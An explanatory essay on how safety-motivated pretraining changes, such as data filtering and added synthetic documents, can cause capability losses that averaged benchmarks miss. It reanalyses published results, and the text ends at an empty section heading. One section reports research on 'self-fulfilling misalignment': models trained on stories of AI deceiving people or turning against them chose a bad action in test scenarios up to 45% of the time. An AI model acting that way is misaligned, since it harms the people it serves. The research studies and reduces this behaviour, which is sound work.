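# Capability losses from safety-shaped pretraining that standard benchmarks miss

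## Safety-shaped pretraining and how its cost is reported

Safety-shaped pretraining is any deliberate change, made for safety, to the text a language model first learns from or to how it learns from that text. For example, developers want their models to know little about making biological weapons, and the simplest way to keep that knowledge out of a model is to leave the relevant text out of its training data. Developers may also add text, or rewrite and label the text they keep. They usually report, based on a few general tests, that these changes cause little or no loss of capability.

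Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to better predict each next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Midtraining, which some developers call annealing, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of annealing for its 6.9-billion-parameter models.

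For a long time, developers put most of their safety effort into post-training. But it is hard to remove what a model has already learned, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for download, can undo its refusals with a little more training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call filtering pretraining text one of the most common safeguards for such models. For the open-weight model it released in 2025, OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) text that it had built for GPT-4o, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Beam's developers also filtered out "not safe for work" content, which usually means sexual or graphic material, according to the *Beam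 Model Technical Report* (2026).

### How a filter works

A filter is a keyword list or a classifier used to keep documents or tokens out of training. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order, in which filtering follows the removal of low-quality text and duplicates. A classifier scores each document for how harmful it looks, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Scoring a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline first searches for keywords and sends a document to the classifier only if it contains at least two. Over 90% of documents did not need to go to the classifier.

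In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents, 20 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags 40 documents, 16 of which are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Its recall, the share of harmful documents that it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The other 24 flagged documents are false positives, harmless text that the filter removes. If the classifier flags only 14 documents at a threshold of 0.9, 12 of them harmful, precision rises to 86% and recall falls to 60%, so eight harmful documents reach the model instead of four. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.53 at the lower threshold and 0.71 at the higher one.

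Those 24 false positives are 2.4% of the 980 harmless documents, but a filter's mistakes are not spread evenly across topics. If 60 of the harmless documents are about toxicology and 20 of the false positives are among them, the filter has removed a third of the harmless toxicology documents.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested several small language models as scorers on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5. One gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article joked about a glowing ball in the sky that sends radiation at you. Another gave a regional rainfall forecast a 3. Maini and colleagues settled on better scorers, but took the higher of two scores for each document to miss as little harmful text as possible. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to err towards removing too much, which is reasonable when the feared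 outcome is a weapon. Some false positives therefore result from deliberate choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the obstacles to filtering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that release documents for models often omit the amount of filtered data, so the size of the removals in commercial models is often unknown.

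### What developers change

The oldest and most common change is to remove whole documents, and the developer then has to decide what to replace them with. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had then approved, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. A developer who uses random web pages instead ends up with a model trained on the same amount of text but less science.

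*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In loss masking, the model still reads a filtered token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may learn something about the filtered terms from seeing them in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. With either method, a long, harmless article with one harmful paragraph loses only that paragraph. Among models with equally little medical knowledge, those trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering.

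Developers can also add synthetic documents, such as news reports, textbook chapters, stories or lecture notes, that show the behaviour they want. Another language model usually writes these. In *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about AI systems that behave well, amounting to about 1% of all tokens, or about 5 billion. Developers don't have to remove any text from the corpus to make room for such additions.

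Rewriting and labelling keep the harmful text in some form. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages in an educational tone, with context and warnings. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, and then into moral lessons. They also labelled harmful passages by scattering a special marker through them, so that the model would associate the marker with harm. During generation, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Rewriting can also remove facts. One original page was the caption to a picture postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about an old postcard, and the passage that Maini and colleagues print omits the year and the town.

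Finally, a developer can leave the text unchanged and control which part of the model learns from it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that lets only a separate, removable set of artificial neurons learn from, say, virology text, while the rest of the network stays frozen. Deleting that set removes most of what the model learned from that text. Anthropic had not used the method in any production model.

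### The usual yardsticks

Researchers divide a model's knowledge into a forget domain, which the filter is meant to keep the model from learning, and a retain domain, which it is meant to leave intact. A good filter lowers performance only on the forget domain. Researchers mostly disagree about how to measure performance on the retain domain.

The most direct measure is loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the model gives the two correct tokens of a tiny test text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 2.8, which means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Loss can be measured on any text, without exam questions, but a small difference in loss is hard to translate into anything a user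 would notice. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into a compute slowdown, the number of times more compute the filtered model used than an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. On medical text, their largest model had a slowdown of over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

Multiple-choice tests are also common. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has exam questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. For the forget domain, many researchers use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test in the same format that covers knowledge close to, but short of, weapons-making.

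Developers then tend to average several such tests. Tice and colleagues report the capability loss from their method as a drop of at most 4 percentage points in the average of seven tests. Maini and colleagues report a nine-test average of 42.8% for the model trained on raw data and 42.9% for the one trained on filtered, rewritten and added text. But TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, while Winogrande, a test of common-sense reading, rose from 57.5% to 60.6%. With only one model of each kind, some of these changes may be noise, but the average would also hide a real loss of factual recall.

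### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

A typical report on capability losses from safety-shaped pretraining comes from Anthropic. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) aimed to keep information about CBRN weapons out of a model without making it worse at anything else.

Chen and colleagues compared half a dozen kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless ones by answering MMLU questions in chemistry and biology, and harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, working from written rules, scored best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, which they had trained on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the small one and tried adding either a list of dangerous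 names or a second check by the large model. The names made no consistent difference. The model trained on data filtered with the second check showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the one trained on unfiltered data, even though the large model had been the best classifier on the test documents. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents, so a high F1 on those documents is weak evidence about what a filter does to a real corpus. They also read samples of what the filter had flagged and found the right kind of material there.

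Next they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered examples. To keep the numbers equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool. This is sound design, because otherwise the filtered model might do worse merely from having less training data. But it also means that extra harmless documents replaced the ones removed, which would not be possible for a developer who has already used all the good text available.

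For the multiple-choice tests they scored the filtered model by how much of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing it kept:

score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

For code and prose, the score is 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a 5% rise in perplexity gives 0.95. On both scales, 1 means no change.

At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). The lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction they give in their summary. They found "no significant drop" on MMLU, code and prose. The full results also cover mathematics and the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. Mathematics results were noisy, worse at some thresholds and better at others. Chemistry and biology accuracy held up at the chosen threshold but suffered most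 when the filter was too aggressive, so Chen and colleagues used those questions to choose among the filters.

The result is real, and it includes neighbouring sciences, which is more than many developers offer. But removing the targeted text changed the score on a test of that very knowledge by 2.9 points. A side effect in a small field that no test targeted would have to be much larger or much wider to show up in a general score. If the reported margins are standard errors, and if the tests of harmless knowledge were about as precise, the difference between two models is uncertain by almost 0.6 points, which would hide a true loss of half a point. The same tests were also used both to choose the filter and to report the capability loss, which tends to make the loss look smaller.

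Of the three tests in the summary, MMLU measures knowledge through four-option exam questions in standard English. The code test measures how well the model predicts program text, and the prose test measures how well it predicts ordinary writing, with a single score for all of it. None of the tests measures how well the model writes its own answers or judges whether a message is harmful. They also don't give separate scores for the fields closest to weapons, such as toxicology, or for slang, regional speech or novels.

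*Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), nevertheless cites the experiment as a sign that filtering can weaken performance in one domain while "leaving performance in other domains largely intact". Casper and colleagues, however, treat it as an open question whether filtering out data from one domain has substantial unintended effects on another.

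A finding of "no significant drop" means only that scores on the chosen tests did not fall significantly, and those tests could miss at least five kinds of loss. A filter for weapons text can also remove harmless text from related fields, such as vaccine research. Facts that appear in only a few documents can be lost when those documents are removed. A model that has read little harmful text may be bad at recognising it, which is a problem if the model is used as a moderator. A model handles dialects and informal language less well if a classifier mistakes them for abuse. A filter may remove fiction because it cannot tell fictional murders, threats and sex from real ones.

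## Why averages and perplexity can miss a loss

A filtered model can lose most of its ability in one small field while its average loss barely changes. The average over a test text is a weighted sum of the losses on its slices. A slice is a defined part of the text, such as one dialect or one scientific field, and its weight w is its share of the tokens:

average loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Suppose veterinary toxicology makes up 0.1% of the tokens, and filtering raises the loss on those tokens from 2.5 to 3.5. The average loss rises by 0.001, which raises overall perplexity by 0.1%. On Chen and colleagues' scale, where 1 means no change, the filtered model scores 0.999. But perplexity on the veterinary toxicology tokens rises from 12 to 33, a factor of 2.7.

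Even a total collapse on the slice would barely change overall perplexity. A model that picks at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. If the loss on the slice rose from 2.5 to 10.8, the model could no longer write a sentence about toxicology, but overall perplexity would rise by only 0.8%. Small gains elsewhere can also cancel the change. In the first example, a fall of 0.001 in the loss on the other 99.9% of the text would leave the average unchanged.

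Testing on held-out text from the filtered corpus can make this worse, because the filter has removed the slice from the test too, leaving it with close to zero weight in the average. Developers also cannot compare two datasets by each model's loss on its own training text, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its quality, as noted in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025).

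### Averages that rise while a part falls

Averages of benchmark scores have the same weakness, because an average can rise even while one of its parts falls. One example comes from filtering for quality, not safety. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) started from C4, a large collection of web pages. They used a classifier to score each document by how much it resembled text from Wikipedia and books, then removed the lowest-scoring documents at four thresholds. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on more than two dozen question-answering datasets, grouped by where their text came from. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to the model trained on all the data.

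| Share of data kept | Average of all datasets | Biomedicine | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.1 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | +3.7 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +1.7 | −6.7 |

Every one of these filters improved the model's average score. "Books" is a single dataset, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. If each of 27 datasets counts equally, a 6.7-point fall in one lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which gains elsewhere easily offset.

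The Books score fell at all four thresholds, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the 2.2-point fall, even with only one dataset and one model per threshold. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 27% of the data with the highest quality scores, the Books score rose by 2.1 points while the average fell by 3.1. The damage would have been hard to predict from the data. The classifier rated books among the best text, so one might have expected a test about books to gain.

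Developers can also make this happen without noticing, by choosing their data according to the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes an experiment in which researchers did this on purpose. They ranked web documents by similarity to practice questions from ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, TriviaQA and Winogrande, and kept the top 10% of the tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of this text averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for a model trained on unfiltered text. On 39 other tests, both models averaged 44.2%. A model trained with an ordinary quality filter scored lower than the targeted model on the ten benchmarks, at 64.8%, but higher on the other 39, at 46.3%. On the symbolic problem-solving tests among those 39, scores fell from 22.5% with unfiltered text to 20.8% with the targeted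 text.

None of this was a safety measure, but a developer who tries several safety filters and keeps the one with the best headline average is doing a milder version of the same thing by hand. So is a developer who replaces the removed text with documents that resemble exam questions. In both cases, the average could rise even if the model had lost a field that the tests don't cover. The seven-test average that Tice and colleagues report for their added documents can't rule out such a loss.

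The most extreme case is in *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models. Its developers deliberately trained one version on the benchmarks' own test questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests rose from 67.1% to 70.1%, and its MMLU score from 52.0% to 64.9%, but its score on the French version of BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, fell from 71.9% to 56.7%. The developers also had a larger model rate how well each version continued a short story, on a scale from 1 to 5. As the share of test questions in the training text rose to 50%, the ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar stayed about the same. Scores on a few benchmarks left out of the training text mostly held steady or rose, one by 17 points, so adding similar benchmarks would not have revealed the weaker writing.

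### Small tests and single runs

It would seem enough to look at the parts separately, but the parts are often so small that their scores are noisy. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's roughly 450 high-school and college biology questions. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap too much with the weapons test. For a model that gets half of the 450 right, the standard error is √(0.25 / 450), or 2.4 points. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard error of the difference between two models as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 3.3 points if both models have that error. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 points either way. If a filtered model scores 4 points lower than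 an unfiltered one, the interval for the true change runs from a loss of 10.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

The same formula gives about 1.2 points either way for all of MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, and even that is too coarse for many comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models by MMLU score and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, which narrows the interval without adding test questions because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

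All this covers only the variation due to which questions happen to be on the test. Two models also differ because of the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters and the order in which it reads its data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports scores for ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation was 1.10 points on MMLU, 0.84 on TriviaQA, 1.15 on Winogrande and 0.18 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so on MMLU the seed alone could easily produce a gap of up to 3 points.

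If Maini and colleagues' models varied as much from seed to seed, their 1.9-point drop on TriviaQA was 1.6 standard deviations and their 3.1-point gain on Winogrande was 1.9 standard deviations. Both changes could then be due to chance, though factual recall may still have suffered.

The evidence on how much seeds matter is mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained models of five sizes with nine new seeds each and found that training went very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. But their largest model had only 410 million parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the same data order. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was fairly stable, though the paper warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what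 a model can do. In fine-tuning, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between runs about twice as much as expected from the sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

Averages are much steadier than single tests, which is one reason developers like them. The ten models above had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points on the ten-test average. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on average but by 1.6 on a test of grammar. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished the training three times, on different data. The averages over ten tests were 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%, while scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The paper takes this as a sign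 that the average is a reliable measure, which is fair for overall ability. But the average is steady because it dilutes changes on any one test. A real loss of 1.7 points on one of the ten tests would lower the average by only 0.17 points, less than the 0.2-point gap between the highest and lowest of these three averages.

### Questions that a model can answer by guessing

A large test, run on several seeds, can still miss a loss if a model can answer the questions without knowing the subject. Blind guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, but the options often give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might use better reasoning, noticing that the other items are hard to dispose of and inferring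 that the question is about recycling.

O'Brien and colleagues found this problem in WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the weapons-knowledge test. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. When they showed three language models only the options, without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, all three models chose the right answer.

Good guessing makes a loss of knowledge look smaller. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then

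score = k + (1 − k) × g

Suppose that filtering cuts k, the share of questions a model knows the answer to, from 40% to 20%. If the model guesses blindly on the rest, its score falls from 55% to 40%, or 15 points. If it picks the longest option instead, its score falls from 68% to 57%, or 11 points. A model that knew nothing would still score 46% by always picking the longest option.

Real models don't fit this pattern as neatly. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got 73% of the 405 guessable questions right and 43% of the other 868. Their most heavily filtered model got 49% and 35%. The drop was larger on the guessable questions, so guessing from the options probably takes some familiarity with the field. The filtered model scored 40% overall, less than the longest-option trick would have earned, so it wasn't using the trick consistently. But a reader who saw only its 49% on the guessable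 questions would think it knew much more about the subject than it did.

The format of the test also changed the size of the loss. In a second version, the model doesn't see the options side by side. The researchers measure how probable the model finds each answer on its own and count the most probable one as its choice. The filtered model scored 24% on this version, about the same as chance. The filter lowered the score by about 12 points, compared with about 8 on the multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess. The guessable questions therefore understated the loss, which O'Brien and colleagues wanted in this field but which would be damage in a harmless one.

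Tests of harmless knowledge have similar weaknesses. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that saw only the answer options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 settings. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models that reason before answering also do well on modern benchmarks when shown only the options, and do better than earlier models did. The paper argues that some of this success comes from real skill, such as working out the missing question. But that skill can hide lost knowledge, because a model that has forgotten a fact can still get the answer right by deducing which option the examiner intended.

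### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers often test filters on small models, which may know too little for a test to show a loss. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of unfiltered web text scored 27.4% on MMLU, only 2.4 points above guessing. If a filter had removed everything the model knew about all 57 subjects, the score would have fallen by about 2.4 points, a drop that a change of seed could also produce. A model of the same size trained on ten times as much text scored 54.6%, which left much more room for a filter to lower the score.

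The small model also scored 94.0% on SciQ, an easy science test. Models trained on three filtered versions of the same text scored between 94.7% and 95.4%. The small model's ten-test average therefore included SciQ, where scores had almost no room to rise, and another test where they had almost no room to fall. SciQ could still show a loss, but only if the model lost such basic knowledge that it began to fail easy questions.

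Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models, which is a general problem with easy tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score any model has reached. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a count that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

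A model can know a subject much less well than before and still answer saturated questions correctly, as long as it can tell the right option from three wrong ones. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tests models with up to 100 options per question. Scores that were nearly perfect with few options often fell with 100, mainly because the models had trouble telling similar options apart. When unsure, they tended to choose by position in the list. A filter that weakened a model's ability to tell similar answers apart might leave its four-option scores unchanged.

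Some of the strongest models now score above 90% on MMLU, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MMLU scores and favour harder tests, such as GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many academic fields. A loss in advanced science would be easier to see on these tests. But like MMLU, they barely test dialects, fiction or the recognition of harmful text.

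## What adding or removing text about AI does to other abilities

Pretraining data contains a great deal of text about AI, including stories and essays in which AI systems deceive people or turn against them. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model trained on such text may behave badly itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They removed text about AI from the training data of some models and added new text about AI for others. They also gave every model seven tests of general ability and published all the scores, so readers can see the individual results behind the loss of a few points in the average.

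### The models and the text

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. Midtraining used another 50 billion: 25 billion from longer DCLM documents, 24 billion from a higher-quality collection, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the test format. Every model then went through the same post-training. Training one model from scratch took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, so there is only one of each kind.

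Tice and colleagues removed text about AI using a keyword list, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the removed text by drawing again from the remaining documents, so 46.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion pretraining tokens were repeats.

The added text was based on 2,671 test questions that offer an AI a choice between a good and a bad action. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well ("aligned" documents) and about as many in which it chooses badly ("misaligned" documents). For some models, one of these two sets made up about 1% of all tokens throughout training. Others trained on 500 million tokens from one set during midtraining only. A third group finished midtraining as usual and then trained on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic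 documents and half repeated midtraining text.

Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model trained on filtered data 31%, and the model trained on unfiltered data with aligned documents added throughout training 9%.

### The seven tests

Besides MMLU, the tests are ARC Easy (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics), PIQA (common sense about physical objects), IFEval (following precise instructions), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (understanding the letters inside words). The table gives the percentage scores after post-training, and its last column averages the seven rounded scores.

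| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents in midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
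| Unfiltered, aligned documents after midtraining | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Filtered, aligned documents in midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48.4 |
| Filtered, aligned documents after midtraining | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 47.7 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
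| Unfiltered, misaligned documents in midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 47.9 |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents after midtraining | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48.9 |

Filtering alone lowered the average by 1.4 points. Half of that came from CUTE, which fell from 33% to 28%, while no other test moved by more than 2 points. The 5-point fall is probably mostly noise, and removing text about AI is unlikely to make a model worse at spelling. The filtered model that got aligned documents after midtraining is the same model with one billion more tokens of training. It scored 31%, and those tokens are very unlikely to have taught it to spell. The lowest CUTE score, 26%, belongs to a model trained on unfiltered text.

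Four pairs of models differ only in whether text about AI was filtered out of their training data. Filtering lowered the average score by 1.4 points in one pair and raised it by 0.3 to 2.0 points in the other three. These seven tests give no consistent sign that the filtering did any damage.

With aligned documents added throughout training, the unfiltered model's average score fell by 4.6 points, or 4 points using the rounded averages that Tice and colleagues print. Within that average, the IFEval score didn't change, while the ARC Easy and PIQA scores each fell by 11 points. The standard versions of ARC Easy and PIQA have about 2,400 and 1,800 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain falls of that size.

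The model lost over two thirds of its measurable ability on PIQA, but this contributed only 1.6 points to the fall in the average. Each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 16 points to 5. That is a score of 0.31 on the scale Chen and colleagues used for multiple-choice tests, where 1 means no change.

When the aligned documents came late, in or after midtraining, the average fell by only about 2 points, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues write that MMLU and IFEval stayed "largely consistent", which is fair for IFEval, and for MMLU when the documents were spread throughout training, but not for MMLU in these two models. The 6-point drop is nearly four times the standard deviation of the difference between two models that differ only in random seed, judging by the ten 7-billion-parameter models described earlier.

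### Checking the explanations

Tice and colleagues offer three reasons why the scores might have fallen. DCLM's developers had tuned it on several benchmarks, so any untuned addition might lower those scores. The models that got documents throughout training were also trained on their ordinary text in a different order. And the drop might be chance, since without repeated runs nobody knows how much the scores vary. Comparing the eleven models gives a partial test of the first two reasons.

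If tuning is the reason, scores should fall more on the four tests that DCLM's makers used for tuning (MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA) than on the other three, and they did. With aligned documents throughout training, the unfiltered model lost an average of 7.3 points on the tuned tests and 1 point on the others. In eight of the table's nine comparisons between a model with added documents and the same kind of model without them, the change in score was worse on the tuned tests. PopQA weakens this evidence, because it is one of the untuned tests and a model that scores 11% on it can't fall much further.

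But tuning doesn't explain why the filter made such a difference. The filtered model trained on the same aligned documents throughout scored 84% on ARC Easy and 66% on PIQA, about the same as the filtered model without them. It did worse in mathematics, scoring 24% on GSM8K instead of 35%. If 1% of untuned text lowered ARC Easy scores by 11 points, it should have done so in this model too.

PIQA has the clearest pattern in the table. All six unfiltered models with added documents scored below the unfiltered baseline. They scored 63% when the documents were added after midtraining, 58% when they were added during midtraining, and 54% or 55% when they were added throughout. Aligned and misaligned documents gave almost the same scores. None of the three filtered models with added documents fell by more than a point. This pattern is unlikely to be chance, and none of the three reasons explains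 it. The best guess is that it comes from something about the unfiltered runs other than the documents' content, but the published scores aren't enough to identify it.

Data order can explain only part of the losses, because it applies only to the models trained from scratch with documents mixed in. The models that got documents in midtraining started from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint, and those that got them afterwards also shared its midtraining. These models therefore had the same first 500 billion tokens as the baseline, and they are the ones that lost 6 points on MMLU.

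MMLU fell to 47% only in the two models that had read ordinary text about AI and then, late in training, text about well-behaved AIs. The same quantity of misaligned documents, added at the same points in training, left MMLU at 53% and 52%, and aligned documents lowered the filtered models' scores by only a point. Ordinary crowding-out of knowledge would not produce this pattern. Two models reaching the same score makes chance less likely, but both read the same 500 million tokens of documents and had the same post-training, so they are not fully independent.

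Repeated runs would settle much of this. They are expensive for models trained from scratch, but the models that got documents after midtraining need only the last billion tokens and the 4 billion of post-training repeated. That is under 1% of the tokens in a full run, or a few hundred dollars at the prices Tice and colleagues quote. Training one model on a billion extra tokens of ordinary text would also help, because their table has no such control. Extra training may change scores even when the text has nothing to do with AI, because midtraining ends with a learning rate of zero and extra training raises it again (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters).

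Ordinary midtraining can also change individual benchmark scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that GSM8K rose sharply at the start of midtraining and then declined, and that OpenBookQA, a science test, also fell. The GSM8K decline disappeared in post-training, and the report suggests that the model had temporarily specialised in the midtraining text. Tice and colleagues tested their models after post-training, so any temporary losses may have recovered by then. Post-training can also hide losses from pretraining. Tice and colleagues' post-training included tens of thousands of school mathematics problems, so a model that learned less arithmetic from the web could have caught up before it was tested on GSM8K.

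### When the change starts

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, though they changed unsafe text in general, not text about AI. Following Maini and colleagues, they rewrote harmful pages, turned the worst into refusals, and marked harmful passages. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model trained on the changed data from the start, one switched to it from safe text after 20% of training, another switched after 60%, and one trained only on safe text.

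| Changed data starts after | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 37.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 41.1% |

Sam and colleagues conclude that changing the data does little harm to other abilities and that starting early may even help. The average scores lie within 1.6 points of each other, which supports this conclusion. But the score on TriviaQA, the test of factual recall, more than halved between the first row and the third. The model whose data was changed from the start and the model whose data was never changed differ by 1.1 points on average, and TriviaQA accounts for about 1 point of that. On the other six tests the two models are practically equal.

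The fall is too large and regular to be noise. It may have come from the facts in unsafe pages, which rewriting preserves in some form and filtering removes. Sam and colleagues credit the quality of the synthetic text, which they think the model learns from efficiently. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because, as they acknowledge, a model that switched earlier also read more synthetic text. They also didn't train a model on raw, unfiltered data, so the table compares one safety measure with another and doesn't show how much any of them reduces performance.

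Timing also affects safety. With ordinary sampling, the models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest before any post-training. A developer choosing between them might reasonably ignore the 1.1-point difference in their average scores, without knowing that one answers 10.0% of trivia questions and the other only 5.8%.

Tice and colleagues found the opposite effect of timing. Adding text late in training reduced other abilities less, on average, than adding it throughout. But Sam and colleagues' early start replaced missing text with rewritten text that still contained facts, while Tice and colleagues added stories about AI to a full corpus, so there is no reason to expect the same timing to be best for both.

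### What the keyword list removed

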